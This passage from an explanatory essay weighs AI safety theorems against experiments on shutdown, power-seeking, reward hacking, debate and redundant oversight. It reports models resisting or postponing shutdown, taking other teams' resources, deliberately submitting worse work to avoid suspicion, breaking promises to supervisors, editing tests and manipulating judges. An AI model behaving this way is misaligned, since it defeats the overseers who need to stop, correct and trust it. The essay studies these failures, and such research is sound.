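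Models failed to stop in 3.6% of trials on Terminal-Bench 2, 0.8% on the other benchmark, and 1.4% in the developers' conversations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in all three settings. The open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B failed to stop in 11.7% of trials on Terminal-Bench 2 but only 0.9% on the other benchmark.

In an earlier version without the signature check, the rates were usually much higher. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen's was 47.5%, and Fable 5's was 23.0% instead of zero. The off-switch game predicts a change in this direction, because a robot has a reason to defer only if the signal to stop reflects a person's judgement rather than a random event such as a lightning strike. But the version with signatures also had clearer instructions on how to stop, which could explain some or all of the improvement.

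Obedience alone doesn't show that a model is deferring to the right person. Biyani and colleagues hid shutdown requests in files and query results that models read while working. The models should have ignored these requests, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely resisted genuine ones, stopped in 26 of 32 cases. Fable 5 stopped in one and Qwen in none.

Some models also kept working after confirming that a request was genuine, which accounted for 60.8% of the failures in the developers' conversations, or roughly 180 of 21,000 trials. The model Kimi K3 verified one request and then postponed the shutdown because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". When warned that it had used 95% of its token budget and must stop, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". These statements suggest that unfinished work was part of the cause, though a model's stated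 reason may not be its real one.

Such tests probably miss some kinds of resistance. For example, an agent that talked its operator out of sending the request would get a perfect score. The models were also pursuing goals given in their instructions, so the results don't show how a model would behave if it had developed its own goal in training. Models may also recognize that they are being tested.

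### What "most reward functions" means

The theorems about power-seeking concern the broader claim that agents with very different goals will tend to stay on and keep their options open. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this claim for Markov decision processes. In these models, an agent moves from state to state by choosing actions, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy can beat on total reward.

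Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or stay on and then settle permanently in one of three other states. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four final states, and shutdown gets the 4 in six of them. In the other 18, an agent that optimizes only for long-run reward does best by staying on. With 99 alternatives to shutdown instead of three, shutdown would be best in only 1% of the arrangements.

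"Most reward functions" roughly means most of the versions produced by taking any reward function and shuffling its values among the states. If one action leads to a larger set of options that contains a copy of the set another action leads to, the first action is optimal for at least as many of these versions as the second. Turner and colleagues similarly define power as the average, across many possible goals, of the best score an agent can achieve. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state averages 1/2, while one that can choose between two states averages 2/3.

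The theorem counts reward functions, but it doesn't predict which one a developer will choose or what a trained system will pursue. Using a result about most reward functions to conclude what a particular system will probably do also requires assuming that the shuffled versions are about equally likely. That assumption is natural for someone who knows nothing about the system, much as independent noise was for someone who knew nothing about the chip. But developers choose rewards deliberately, and they can reward an agent for shutting down.

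The other idealization is optimality. Turner and colleagues left extending the theory to learned policies for future work. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed that the agent doesn't have to be optimal, as long as its choices are "retargetable", meaning that changing some parameter can redirect them towards different outcomes. For example, an agent that usually picks the highest-scoring option but sometimes errs is not optimal, yet changing the scores still redirects it. If more outcomes require staying on than shutting down, most settings of the scores will direct it towards staying on. The theorem therefore doesn't assume optimality, but it still counts settings without accounting for how likely each one is.

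In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to include training in the theory. As Thorstad describes their model, training determines how an agent behaves in the situations it has met, and every reward function consistent with that behaviour is equally likely to be the one it learned. If a reward function favours shutdown in a new situation, swapping its rewards for shutdown and some other state gives an equally likely function that favours staying on. With enough such states, shutdown becomes very unlikely.

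Thorstad attacks the premise of equal likelihood. He imagines an agent that comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time. If its training had no bearing on new situations, the agent would have at most a one-half chance of not stealing the snake, however well it had learned not to steal anything else. Language models carry over what they learn from similar cases, so the premise describes them poorly. But the objection doesn't show that they carry over the right lesson about shutdown.

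### Turner's own criticism

Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) states the main condition. The theory predicts power-seeking only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". Two years later, Turner argued that people who worried about AI had assumed this condition held.

Turner (2024) argues in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that influential early books and papers misunderstood reinforcement learning, the method of training a system by rewarding some of its outputs. A reward adjusts the system's parameters and need not become its goal. A model rewarded for correct sums may simply learn to add, without representing the reward at all. If trained models are generally like this, the power-seeking theorems remain true but have little bearing on them. Turner, who helped prove those theorems, is disputing whether a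 premise applies, as Kalai does with the threshold theorem.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models for the behaviour directly, using seven office-like computer tasks that each had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. Some shortcuts involved taking resources, such as another team's cloud credits, and others involved tampering with shutdown controls. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

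That percentage is a share of runs, so it can't be compared with the 18 arrangements out of 24 in the example above, which are a share of reward functions. The theorems would not have helped predict the percentage or which models would account for it.

The experiment gives better evidence about the cause because Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues changed one condition at a time. When they blocked the official procedure, the number of shortcuts rose from 4 to 37 in 210 runs. In a version where the rules permitted the shortcut, making it useless lowered the rate by 7.6 percentage points. Telling the models that the task was critical did not change the average rate. So models take shortcuts more often when shortcuts help them finish the task. This is the basic idea behind instrumental convergence, the claim that many different goals call for the same means.

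The stronger claim that capable agents gather power by default had much less support. In most cases the model tried the official route first and took the shortcut only after that failed. When the official route was blocked and the model was 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the problem and left the task unfinished. The researchers found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, reminding them of the policy reduced the number of shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4.

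### Why an imperfect reward is risky

Developers rarely have a formula for what they really want, so they reward something they can measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when such a proxy is safe. They call it unhackable if an increase in the expected proxy reward can never reduce the expected true reward. A proxy is therefore hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

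$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)>J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi)<J_{\text{true}}(\pi'),$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward.

Very few proxies pass this test. Suppose an hour of a cleaning robot's time is worth 2 in the kitchen, 1 in the bathroom and 0 if it stands idle. The proxy reward is 1 for each hour in the kitchen and 0 for each hour in the bathroom or idle.

| How the robot spends its time | Proxy reward per hour | True reward per hour |
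|---|---|---|
| All in the bathroom | 0 | 1 |
| 40% in the kitchen, 60% idle | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| All in the kitchen | 1 | 2 |

Moving from the first row to the second raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. The proxy is hackable because it leaves something out, even though nothing it contains is false.

The general reason is that expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent does each thing in each state. One can picture the possible mixtures of behaviour as points on a field, with each reward function as a steady slope across it. Unless the two slopes point in exactly the same direction, some step goes up one and down the other. Skalse and colleagues proved that when an agent can follow any policy, including random mixtures, a proxy can be unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant. (The exception is a proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward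 does, which hardly counts as a proxy.)

The theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't imply disaster. In the example, a robot that maximizes the proxy spends all its time in the kitchen, which is also what its owner would most like. The outcome depends on what else the robot can do. If it could get a proxy reward of 3 an hour by covering dirt so that a camera sees a clean floor, then with unlimited optimization it would do that all day, for a true reward of 0.

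The theorem assumes that the agent can reach every possible policy, but real training reaches only some. Like the early threshold proofs, it addresses the worst case, so it is probably too pessimistic about ordinary training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the theorem's definition particularly strict, and proves that a repaired proxy can satisfy it if the comparison covers only the proxy's best policy and one reference policy.

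Reward hacking is nevertheless common. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides the cases into two overlapping groups, those where the scoring rule rewards the wrong thing and those where the rule is reasonable but the agent exploits a bug or omission in its environment, such as permission to edit the tests that grade its code. The second group is a problem for anyone trying to prove a reward safe, because a proof covers only the actions in the formal description. Google's engineers had a comparable problem with leakage, in which qubits entered states that the simplest noise models didn't include.

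### Models that aim at the grader

A model that hacks its reward may have learned one narrow trick, or it may be working out what its grader checks and producing that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety group Apollo Research try to distinguish the two. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

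In 2026 there were already signs that some models serve their grader rather than their users. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic's Mythos gained access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". METR, an independent evaluator, recorded a higher cheating rate for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested. But isolated cases can't show how far a model's ordinary good behaviour depends on the grader, because a model that serves its users and one that serves its grader act alike as long as the grader rewards what users want.

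To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues changed what the models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents that implied the grader preferred one thing and the developer or users another. A second copy got the reverse. Many of the preferences were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks in code, so neither choice was better in itself. If each copy then followed its supposed grader on the same task, the beliefs were the likely cause of the difference.

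They first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks, perhaps because that training had been less effective.

The team then examined four stages of a version of o3's reinforcement learning run without safety training. On 14 sets of coding tasks, the models' preference for the grader grew on average during training, while preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

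The clearest result came from a test of honesty in which a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then could not finish its task without it. An early version of o3 broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

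Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, another AI safety group, supplied two models that had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the tests. The one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For the one based on Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

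These results partly answer Turner's criticism. Reward does not necessarily become a model's goal, but some models learn to represent their grader and what it rewards, and to act on that representation. More training can strengthen this tendency. Turner's "insofar as" is therefore a matter of degree that researchers can measure. The evidence so far comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks. It also depends on the invented documents having changed only the models' beliefs, which the team could only partly check.

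No theorem about hackable proxies could have supplied this explanation. Skalse and colleagues' result applies equally to a model that has stumbled on a trick and to one that is studying its grader. Fixing one faulty test may stop the first model, but the second will look for another way to satisfy the grader.

### Theory that researchers can test now

Some newer theory describes the training process, and researchers can test it on existing systems. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts that training moves from simple policies that perform badly to complex ones that perform well. As predicted, when an agent was trained in a gridworld, a small simulated grid, its shortfall in reward dropped in sudden steps while a measure of its policy's complexity rose.

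Thornley's shutdown theorem has also led to experiments. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained gridworld agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, which removes one reason to resist shutdown. The agents came close to the best possible scores on the team's measures. But Thorstad points out that such an agent will often pass up a chance to extend its run, no matter how much more it could achieve with the extra time.

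For language models, the most relevant work is on when training will produce reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Made-up numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that studying the grader, a reward-seeking strategy, works in every training environment, while each local habit works in only one. In each environment, the model starts out 10,000 times as likely to use the local habit as to study the grader. Every ten episodes double the weight of whatever works in them, and training lasts 200 episodes. With one environment, both weights double 20 times, so the habit stays 10,000 times as likely. With the episodes split evenly among 20 environments, each habit's weight doubles only once, while the weight of studying the grader still doubles 20 times. The model then ends up about 50 times as likely to study the grader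 as to use the local habit.

In a single environment, the habit and studying the grader both double 20 times, so the habit keeps its lead. If two environments share the 200 episodes, each habit doubles only 10 times, but studying the grader still doubles 20 times because it works in both. Each habit is then about ten times as common as studying the grader. With ten environments, each habit doubles only twice, and studying the grader becomes about 26 times as common as any of them.

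The result of training also depends on the model's starting point. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which training amplifies tendencies a model already has.

These are still simplified models, and their premises may prove as unrealistic as the assumption that all reward functions are equally likely. But they describe causes and amounts. In *Physics of RL*, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety it needs to take over. The boundary between where it takes over and where it doesn't is close to a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. Experimenters can look for such a line, as Google's team looked for a constant Λ.

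Højmark and colleagues followed a single o3 run as it got longer, so their results don't test the prediction about variety. Their method could be part of a test, though, in which researchers train copies of one model with the same computing budget but different numbers of environments, then measure how strongly each copy follows its grader. If the more varied training didn't produce more reward-seeking, that would be evidence against the theory, and researchers could get it without waiting for a more advanced system.

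## Do proofs about AI debate hold in practice?

Theorems about debate address how people can check the answers of an AI system that knows more than they do, whereas incentive theorems describe what an agent would choose to do. Proofs about debate draw on the theory of interactive proofs, in which a weak but honest verifier questions a powerful prover who may be lying. That theory is part of complexity theory, which also supplied the hardness arguments for BosonSampling and random circuits. When Aaronson moved to OpenAI in 2022, he found AI safety researchers more eager than he was to apply such theorems to powerful AI. His own answer to whether the theorems could help was "maybe, on some level".

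### Settling a long argument with one step

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game for two AI systems and a human judge. Both systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

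A small example shows how a judge can settle a long argument by checking very little of it. Suppose one debater, Alice, says there are 26 prime numbers below 100. There are 25, and she has wrongly counted 91, which is 7 × 13. The judge has time to test only one number. The other debater, Bob, asks Alice to split her total between the numbers below 50 and the rest. She says 15 and 11. The two figures must add up to 26, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks the wrong one, and Alice has to split that range in turn.

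| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 26 | 25 |
| 50–99 | 11 | 10 |
| 75–99 | 5 | 4 |
| 88–99 | 3 | 2 |
| 88–93 | 2 | 1 |
| 91–93 | 1 | 0 |
| 91 | 1 | 0 |

After six splits the judge only has to check whether 91 is prime. Doubling the range adds one more split, so a dispute over $2^{300}$ numbers would take about 300 splits. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have had no wrong figure to pick.

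Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to describe how hard a question this kind of game can settle. They replaced the human judge with a program, $H$, that runs in polynomial time. If one debater offers evidence and the program checks it, the program can settle any question in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. If Bob may reply, Alice needs a statement that survives every possible reply, and each further round moves the game up one level of the polynomial hierarchy. When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question $q$, Alice wins if

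$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\,\forall x_3\cdots\; H(q,x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3,\ldots)=1.$$

In words, she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge accepts. A textbook theorem shows that the problems expressible by formulas of this form are exactly those in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limited number of moves and counting the primes below a huge number. With optimal debaters, a polynomial-time judge can therefore decide any problem in PSPACE.

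Irving and colleagues call these arguments "analogies only", and their one experiment was small. Two AI agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier that acted as judge. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### What the theorem assumes

Applied to real AI systems, the 2018 theorem has four main premises:

- Both debaters play optimally. The proof gives them unlimited computing power, but a trained model has only the strategies it happened to learn.
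- The debaters are equally able and really opposed. A weak critic misses flaws, and two debaters that cooperated could hide them. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which measured how debate works as judges and debaters differ in ability, lists real opposition among its own assumptions.
- The judge decides the last step correctly.
- The honest debater can find the winning argument in a reasonable time.

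A low error rate isn't enough to satisfy the premise about the judge. Suppose the judge in the example always mistakes 91 for a prime but is right about every other number below 100, an error rate of 1%. If Alice includes 91 in her count every time, every debate ends at 91 and she always wins. Random errors do less harm because a debater can't plan around them.

The example also makes Bob's task look easier than it is for large numbers. To pick the half with the wrong count, he has to know the right count for each half, which is easy below 100. For numbers of up to 300 binary digits, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly $2^{150}$ steps, which no computer will ever complete.

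### Flaws that neither side can find

The premise that honest arguments are feasible to find was the first to fail in practice. In 2020 Beth Barnes reported on trials in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters could often build a long argument containing a fatal error that no one could locate. The honest debater could only insist that some step must be wrong. Since a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument, the judge could not tell the two situations apart. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

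*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem of obfuscated arguments with prime numbers. Let $x$ be the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that $x$ is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. One debater, Alice, claims that $x$ is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and $x$ into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of $x$. The other debater, Bob, knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to say which one he would have to factor $x$, and RSA encryption relies on that being infeasible. Alice doesn't know which claim is false either, so she has replaced an easy question, whether $x$ is prime, with one that neither debater can answer.

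The 2018 theorem is still true, because a debater with unlimited computing power would factor $x$, but it doesn't help anyone whose debaters have ordinary computing limits.

### Two new protocols

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras removed the need for unlimited computing power in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). In their protocols, the honest debater runs in polynomial time and still wins against an opponent with unlimited time. The judge answers only a few questions. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in steps small enough for a human to judge. For a large software change, that would mean explaining in advance how and why every piece of the code works.

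This protocol therefore still assumes that such an argument is short enough to write down, which may not be true. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI's own reasoning can be short while the version a human could follow is far too long to produce. Splitting the argument recursively, as in the prime-counting example, would avoid writing it all out but would bring back obfuscation.

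In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, has an easier job. He only has to assign each subclaim a probability of being true, not find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. At the bottom level, a human judges a single small question. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she was right about its direction, and loses if she was wrong.

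Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither side knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false, so her overall claim fails, and gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average she gets

$$0.9\times0.1-0.1\times0.9=0.$$

Alice gains nothing from obfuscation. It could help her only if she could tell the false subclaim from the sound ones, and the theorem shows that Bob can then learn to tell them apart too, using more computation than she does. The bound on his computation includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims at each level. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice can offer only a few at each level.

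Bob's doubts could also defeat an honest argument, so the theorem needs a new premise, called stability. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most an $\epsilon$ chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a $\rho\epsilon$ chance of being wrong, for some modest number $\rho$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies support. If the claim is that most studies support it, $\rho$ is 4, so a 1% doubt about each study leaves at most a 4% doubt about the conclusion. In a chain of 100 steps that must all be right, $\rho$ is 100, so even with only a 1% doubt about each step, it could be certain that some step is wrong.

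For arguments like that chain, the protocol saves no work compared with writing everything out. If a true claim has no stable argument at all, Alice loses and the protocol rejects the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because an honest Bob can still beat a dishonest Alice, on average, whether or not her argument is stable.

The theorem also assumes that an honest Alice can answer every subclaim in her argument correctly, and that the human's answer at the end of the debate is right. It covers only whether answers are correct, and people want more than that from an AI system. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that a debater can follow the rules and argue honestly while using the transcript to disclose information it shouldn't.

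The first published proof was wrong because its main theorem did not follow from its definition of stability, which used conditional probabilities (the chance that one subclaim is true given the others). Three researchers who later joined the project found the error and fixed it by using each subclaim's overall probability instead. The July 2026 version includes the correction.

### How this compares with the quantum repairs

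Fault-tolerance theorists also replaced assumptions that real machines would violate, such as the independence of errors. Their proofs for more general noise required much better gates but still showed that computations of any length are possible.

Debate theorists had to give up part of the conclusion. The 2018 theorem covers all of PSPACE, but the prover-estimator theorem covers only questions whose answer, whether yes or no, has a proof that a computer could check in polynomial time with help from human judgement. That class is large and probably more realistic, but it is thought to be much smaller than PSPACE.

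The independence assumption also appears in the debate literature. The 2025 version of the prover-estimator paper proposed making arguments stable by collecting several pieces of evidence for each subclaim and taking a majority vote. As with the three-bit repetition code, the vote helps little if the pieces of evidence tend to be wrong together. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post, analyzes this problem. Its author doesn't work on debate and had no specialist check the post, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already acknowledged that their judge could not verify independence, and listed the problem as open. Engineers can find out whether two qubits fail together by monitoring both, but nobody has offered a comparable test for two pieces of evidence in a debate.

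All three theorems assume that the judge answers small enough questions correctly, and none of these repairs changed that assumption. The only evidence for it comes from experiments.

### Does debate help the judge?

Early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer that may be wrong. But part of the benefit may have come from the debaters passing on pieces of the text. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. When judges could see everything the debaters saw, they did not consistently do better with debate than when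 answering alone.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible reason for the mixed results. In its experiments, one model proposed an answer to a programming problem or logic puzzle, a second model agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy, mostly because it stopped accepting wrong answers. Debate made no difference in the other two pairings.

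Debate helped when the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarizing them. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so we can't tell from this experiment which one matters more. Five pairings are also too few to establish a rule.

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. This result fits poorly with the theory, in which the power of debate comes from its many rounds. An answer and a single critique correspond only to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. On these tasks, though, one critique was often enough to settle the question, for example by naming an input on which the code fails.

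The largest recent study with human judges is more encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific topics. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose with debate (from 41.3% to 57.6%) but did not improve with consultancy (from 51.3% to 48.8%).

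The 57.6% accuracy is a real improvement on where the judges started, but it is far from reliable oversight, since guessing would give 50%. Results for AI judges varied. When Carro and colleagues gave the models no prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that might be due to chance.

### A direct test of the judge

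*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested the premise that the judge has no exploitable bias. The researchers used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI argued that the culprit was guilty and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, such as a preference for longer arguments or technical jargon. They sometimes rewrote the true side and sometimes the false one, which let them separate the effects of rhetoric and facts.

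Each of 369 people judged one of the 68 debates. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Only 30% of participants could identify which side had used the manipulation, and they were less likely to favor that side.

The figure doesn't show how often debaters would use such tricks, because the researchers told the models to use them. They also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way, so weaker attempts never reached the human participants. But training a debater would also select for whatever works on its judge, and from far more attempts.

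Liu and colleagues also report that people were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Each story had a fixed speaking order, with the culprit's accuser first in two stories and second in the other two. Part of this apparently even bigger bias could therefore come from two stories being easier than the others.

### What happens when debaters train

The theorems are about debaters who have found their best strategies, but none of these experiments let the debaters learn from winning and losing. In an early study that did train debaters this way, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges' accuracy rose by four percentage points. The study left open whether much more training would teach debaters to find the truth or to fool the judge.

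In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied this question using competition-style mathematics problems. They trained a Gemini model with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge's verdicts were the only reward, and the true answers were used only to measure accuracy. Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge by inserting comments in which it pretended to be the judge or the critic. By 60% of the way through training, it did this almost every time. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

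In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic that earned more when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The two-point gain from adding a critic is small. It matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak instead of collapsing, because without known answers nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

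This is the best evidence so far that debate can work as intended, but the result depended on a word limit, which appears in none of the theorems. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, whatever the quality of the solution, because the judge favoured length. A limit of 50 to 150 words fixed this. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. A separate 2026 study by Wells and colleagues, also on mathematics, found that solutions improved while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

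Another of the DeepMind team's experiments bears on the claim that lies are harder to defend than to refute. The team used the known answers to reward a critic for persuading the judge of the truth. The critic could learn to recognize correct solutions, but it made only slow progress at convincing the judge. A debater that can recognize the correct answer may therefore still lose if the judge is hard to persuade.

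The team also found some support for longer debates. When they weakened the judge so that it probably couldn't solve the problems itself, its verdicts were more accurate if the solver could answer the critic. This extra round made no difference with the stronger judge. Extra rounds may therefore matter most when the problems are far too hard for the judge to solve alone, which is the situation the theory is meant for.

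The first attempt to train models on the prover-estimator protocol failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models (one to eight billion parameters) on reading-comprehension questions. The estimator's probabilities did not reliably improve, and the prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou checked the results against each of the theorem's premises and found problems with all of them, including stability and the accuracy of the final check.

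They conclude that the theorem's incentives do not automatically produce strategies that models can learn, and they attribute this to the structure of the training rather than the models' size. Their evidence for that explanation is weak. In the main setup, the prover was updated only every fifth iteration, for at most 100 iterations, and its behaviour barely changed. An eight-billion-parameter model took four days to complete 120 iterations. The models could not yet break a claim into sensible parts, so the results are weak evidence about debaters that have this ability.

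Training may still be difficult even with better models. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of only $1/\rho^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of levels in the debate. With $\rho=4$ and five levels, that is 1/4,096, while the reward for a single round can be as high as 1. Training would have to pick out that advantage from much larger random swings.

Guan and Hou did not test obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol was designed to solve. Nobody seems to have measured $\rho$ for realistic arguments either, so we don't know which of the questions people would want to ask an advanced AI fall within the theorem's scope.

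## Can redundant checking make AI oversight reliable?

A debate can produce the wrong result if its judge makes a mistake. One remedy is to take a majority vote among several judges, as the three-bit code does among its bits. If AI oversight had a counterpart of the threshold theorem, people could build a reliable check out of many imperfect ones.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Ordinary computing had a threshold theorem more than forty years before quantum computing did. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, ran three copies of a network and fed their outputs into a component that takes a majority vote. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability $\eta$, independently of the others, and the voting component itself fails with probability $\epsilon$. The result is then wrong with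 probability

$$\epsilon+(1-2\epsilon)(3\eta^2-2\eta^3)\le\epsilon+3\eta^2.$$

If each copy is wrong 1% of the time ($\eta$) and the voting component fails 0.1% of the time ($\epsilon$), the voted result is wrong about 0.13% of the time if the copies' errors are independent. If their errors might be linked, von Neumann could guarantee only an error rate of at most $\epsilon+3\eta$, or 3.1%. That is worse than the 1% for a single copy, so over many steps the guarantee becomes useless.

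Even with independent errors, voting helps only if components fail less than one time in six, and von Neumann's full construction needs a failure rate below 0.73%. The result can't be more reliable than the last component that handles it. To get around this, he proposed carrying each signal on a bundle of wires, about 20,000 in his examples, and shuffling the wires between stages. Without the shuffling, wires that had branched from the same source would carry the same error into the next vote. He also assumed that every component fails at a constant rate, whatever its inputs and history, and called this assumption "unrealistic".

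In 2016 Paul Christiano asked whether voting could also make AI agents more reliable. He hoped to build capable systems out of many weaker agents, but if any one agent can spoil the result, a system of ten agents that each fail 1% of the time fails almost 10% of the time. In his proposed remedy, reliability amplification, three agents discuss a decision, each propose an action, and vote on which proposals to approve. If two good agents can always outvote a bad one, the system fails only when at least two are bad, which reduces a 1% failure rate to about 0.03%.

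Christiano pointed out that redundant checking is harder with AI agents than with circuits. A circuit has one correct output, but an agent may have many acceptable actions. Suppose there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks at random. If the agents can't recognize one another's good answers, no vote will get the failure rate below 1%. The agents also have to be about equally able, because a malicious agent much cleverer than the others could talk them into a bad choice.

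Christiano's calculation also assumes that agents fail occasionally and at random. Voting makes failure more likely on questions that most agents get wrong. He treated such questions as a separate problem, which he called security amplification.

### Five reviewers

Suppose five reviewers check an AI system's work, and each misses 10% of the faults. They decide by majority, so a fault gets through if at least three miss it. If they err independently, the probability of that is

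$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2+5(0.1)^4(0.9)+(0.1)^5\approx0.86\%.$$

Now suppose that all five reviewers miss the same 5% of faults, perhaps because they learned from the same flawed material. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single event or shared flaw makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail together. If each reviewer still misses 10% of faults overall, each must miss about 5.3% of the remaining faults. The majority misses few of those but all of the shared 5%, so it misses about 5.1% in total.

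| Reviewers | Faults missed if errors are independent | Faults missed with a 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 5.1% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 5.02% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.004% |

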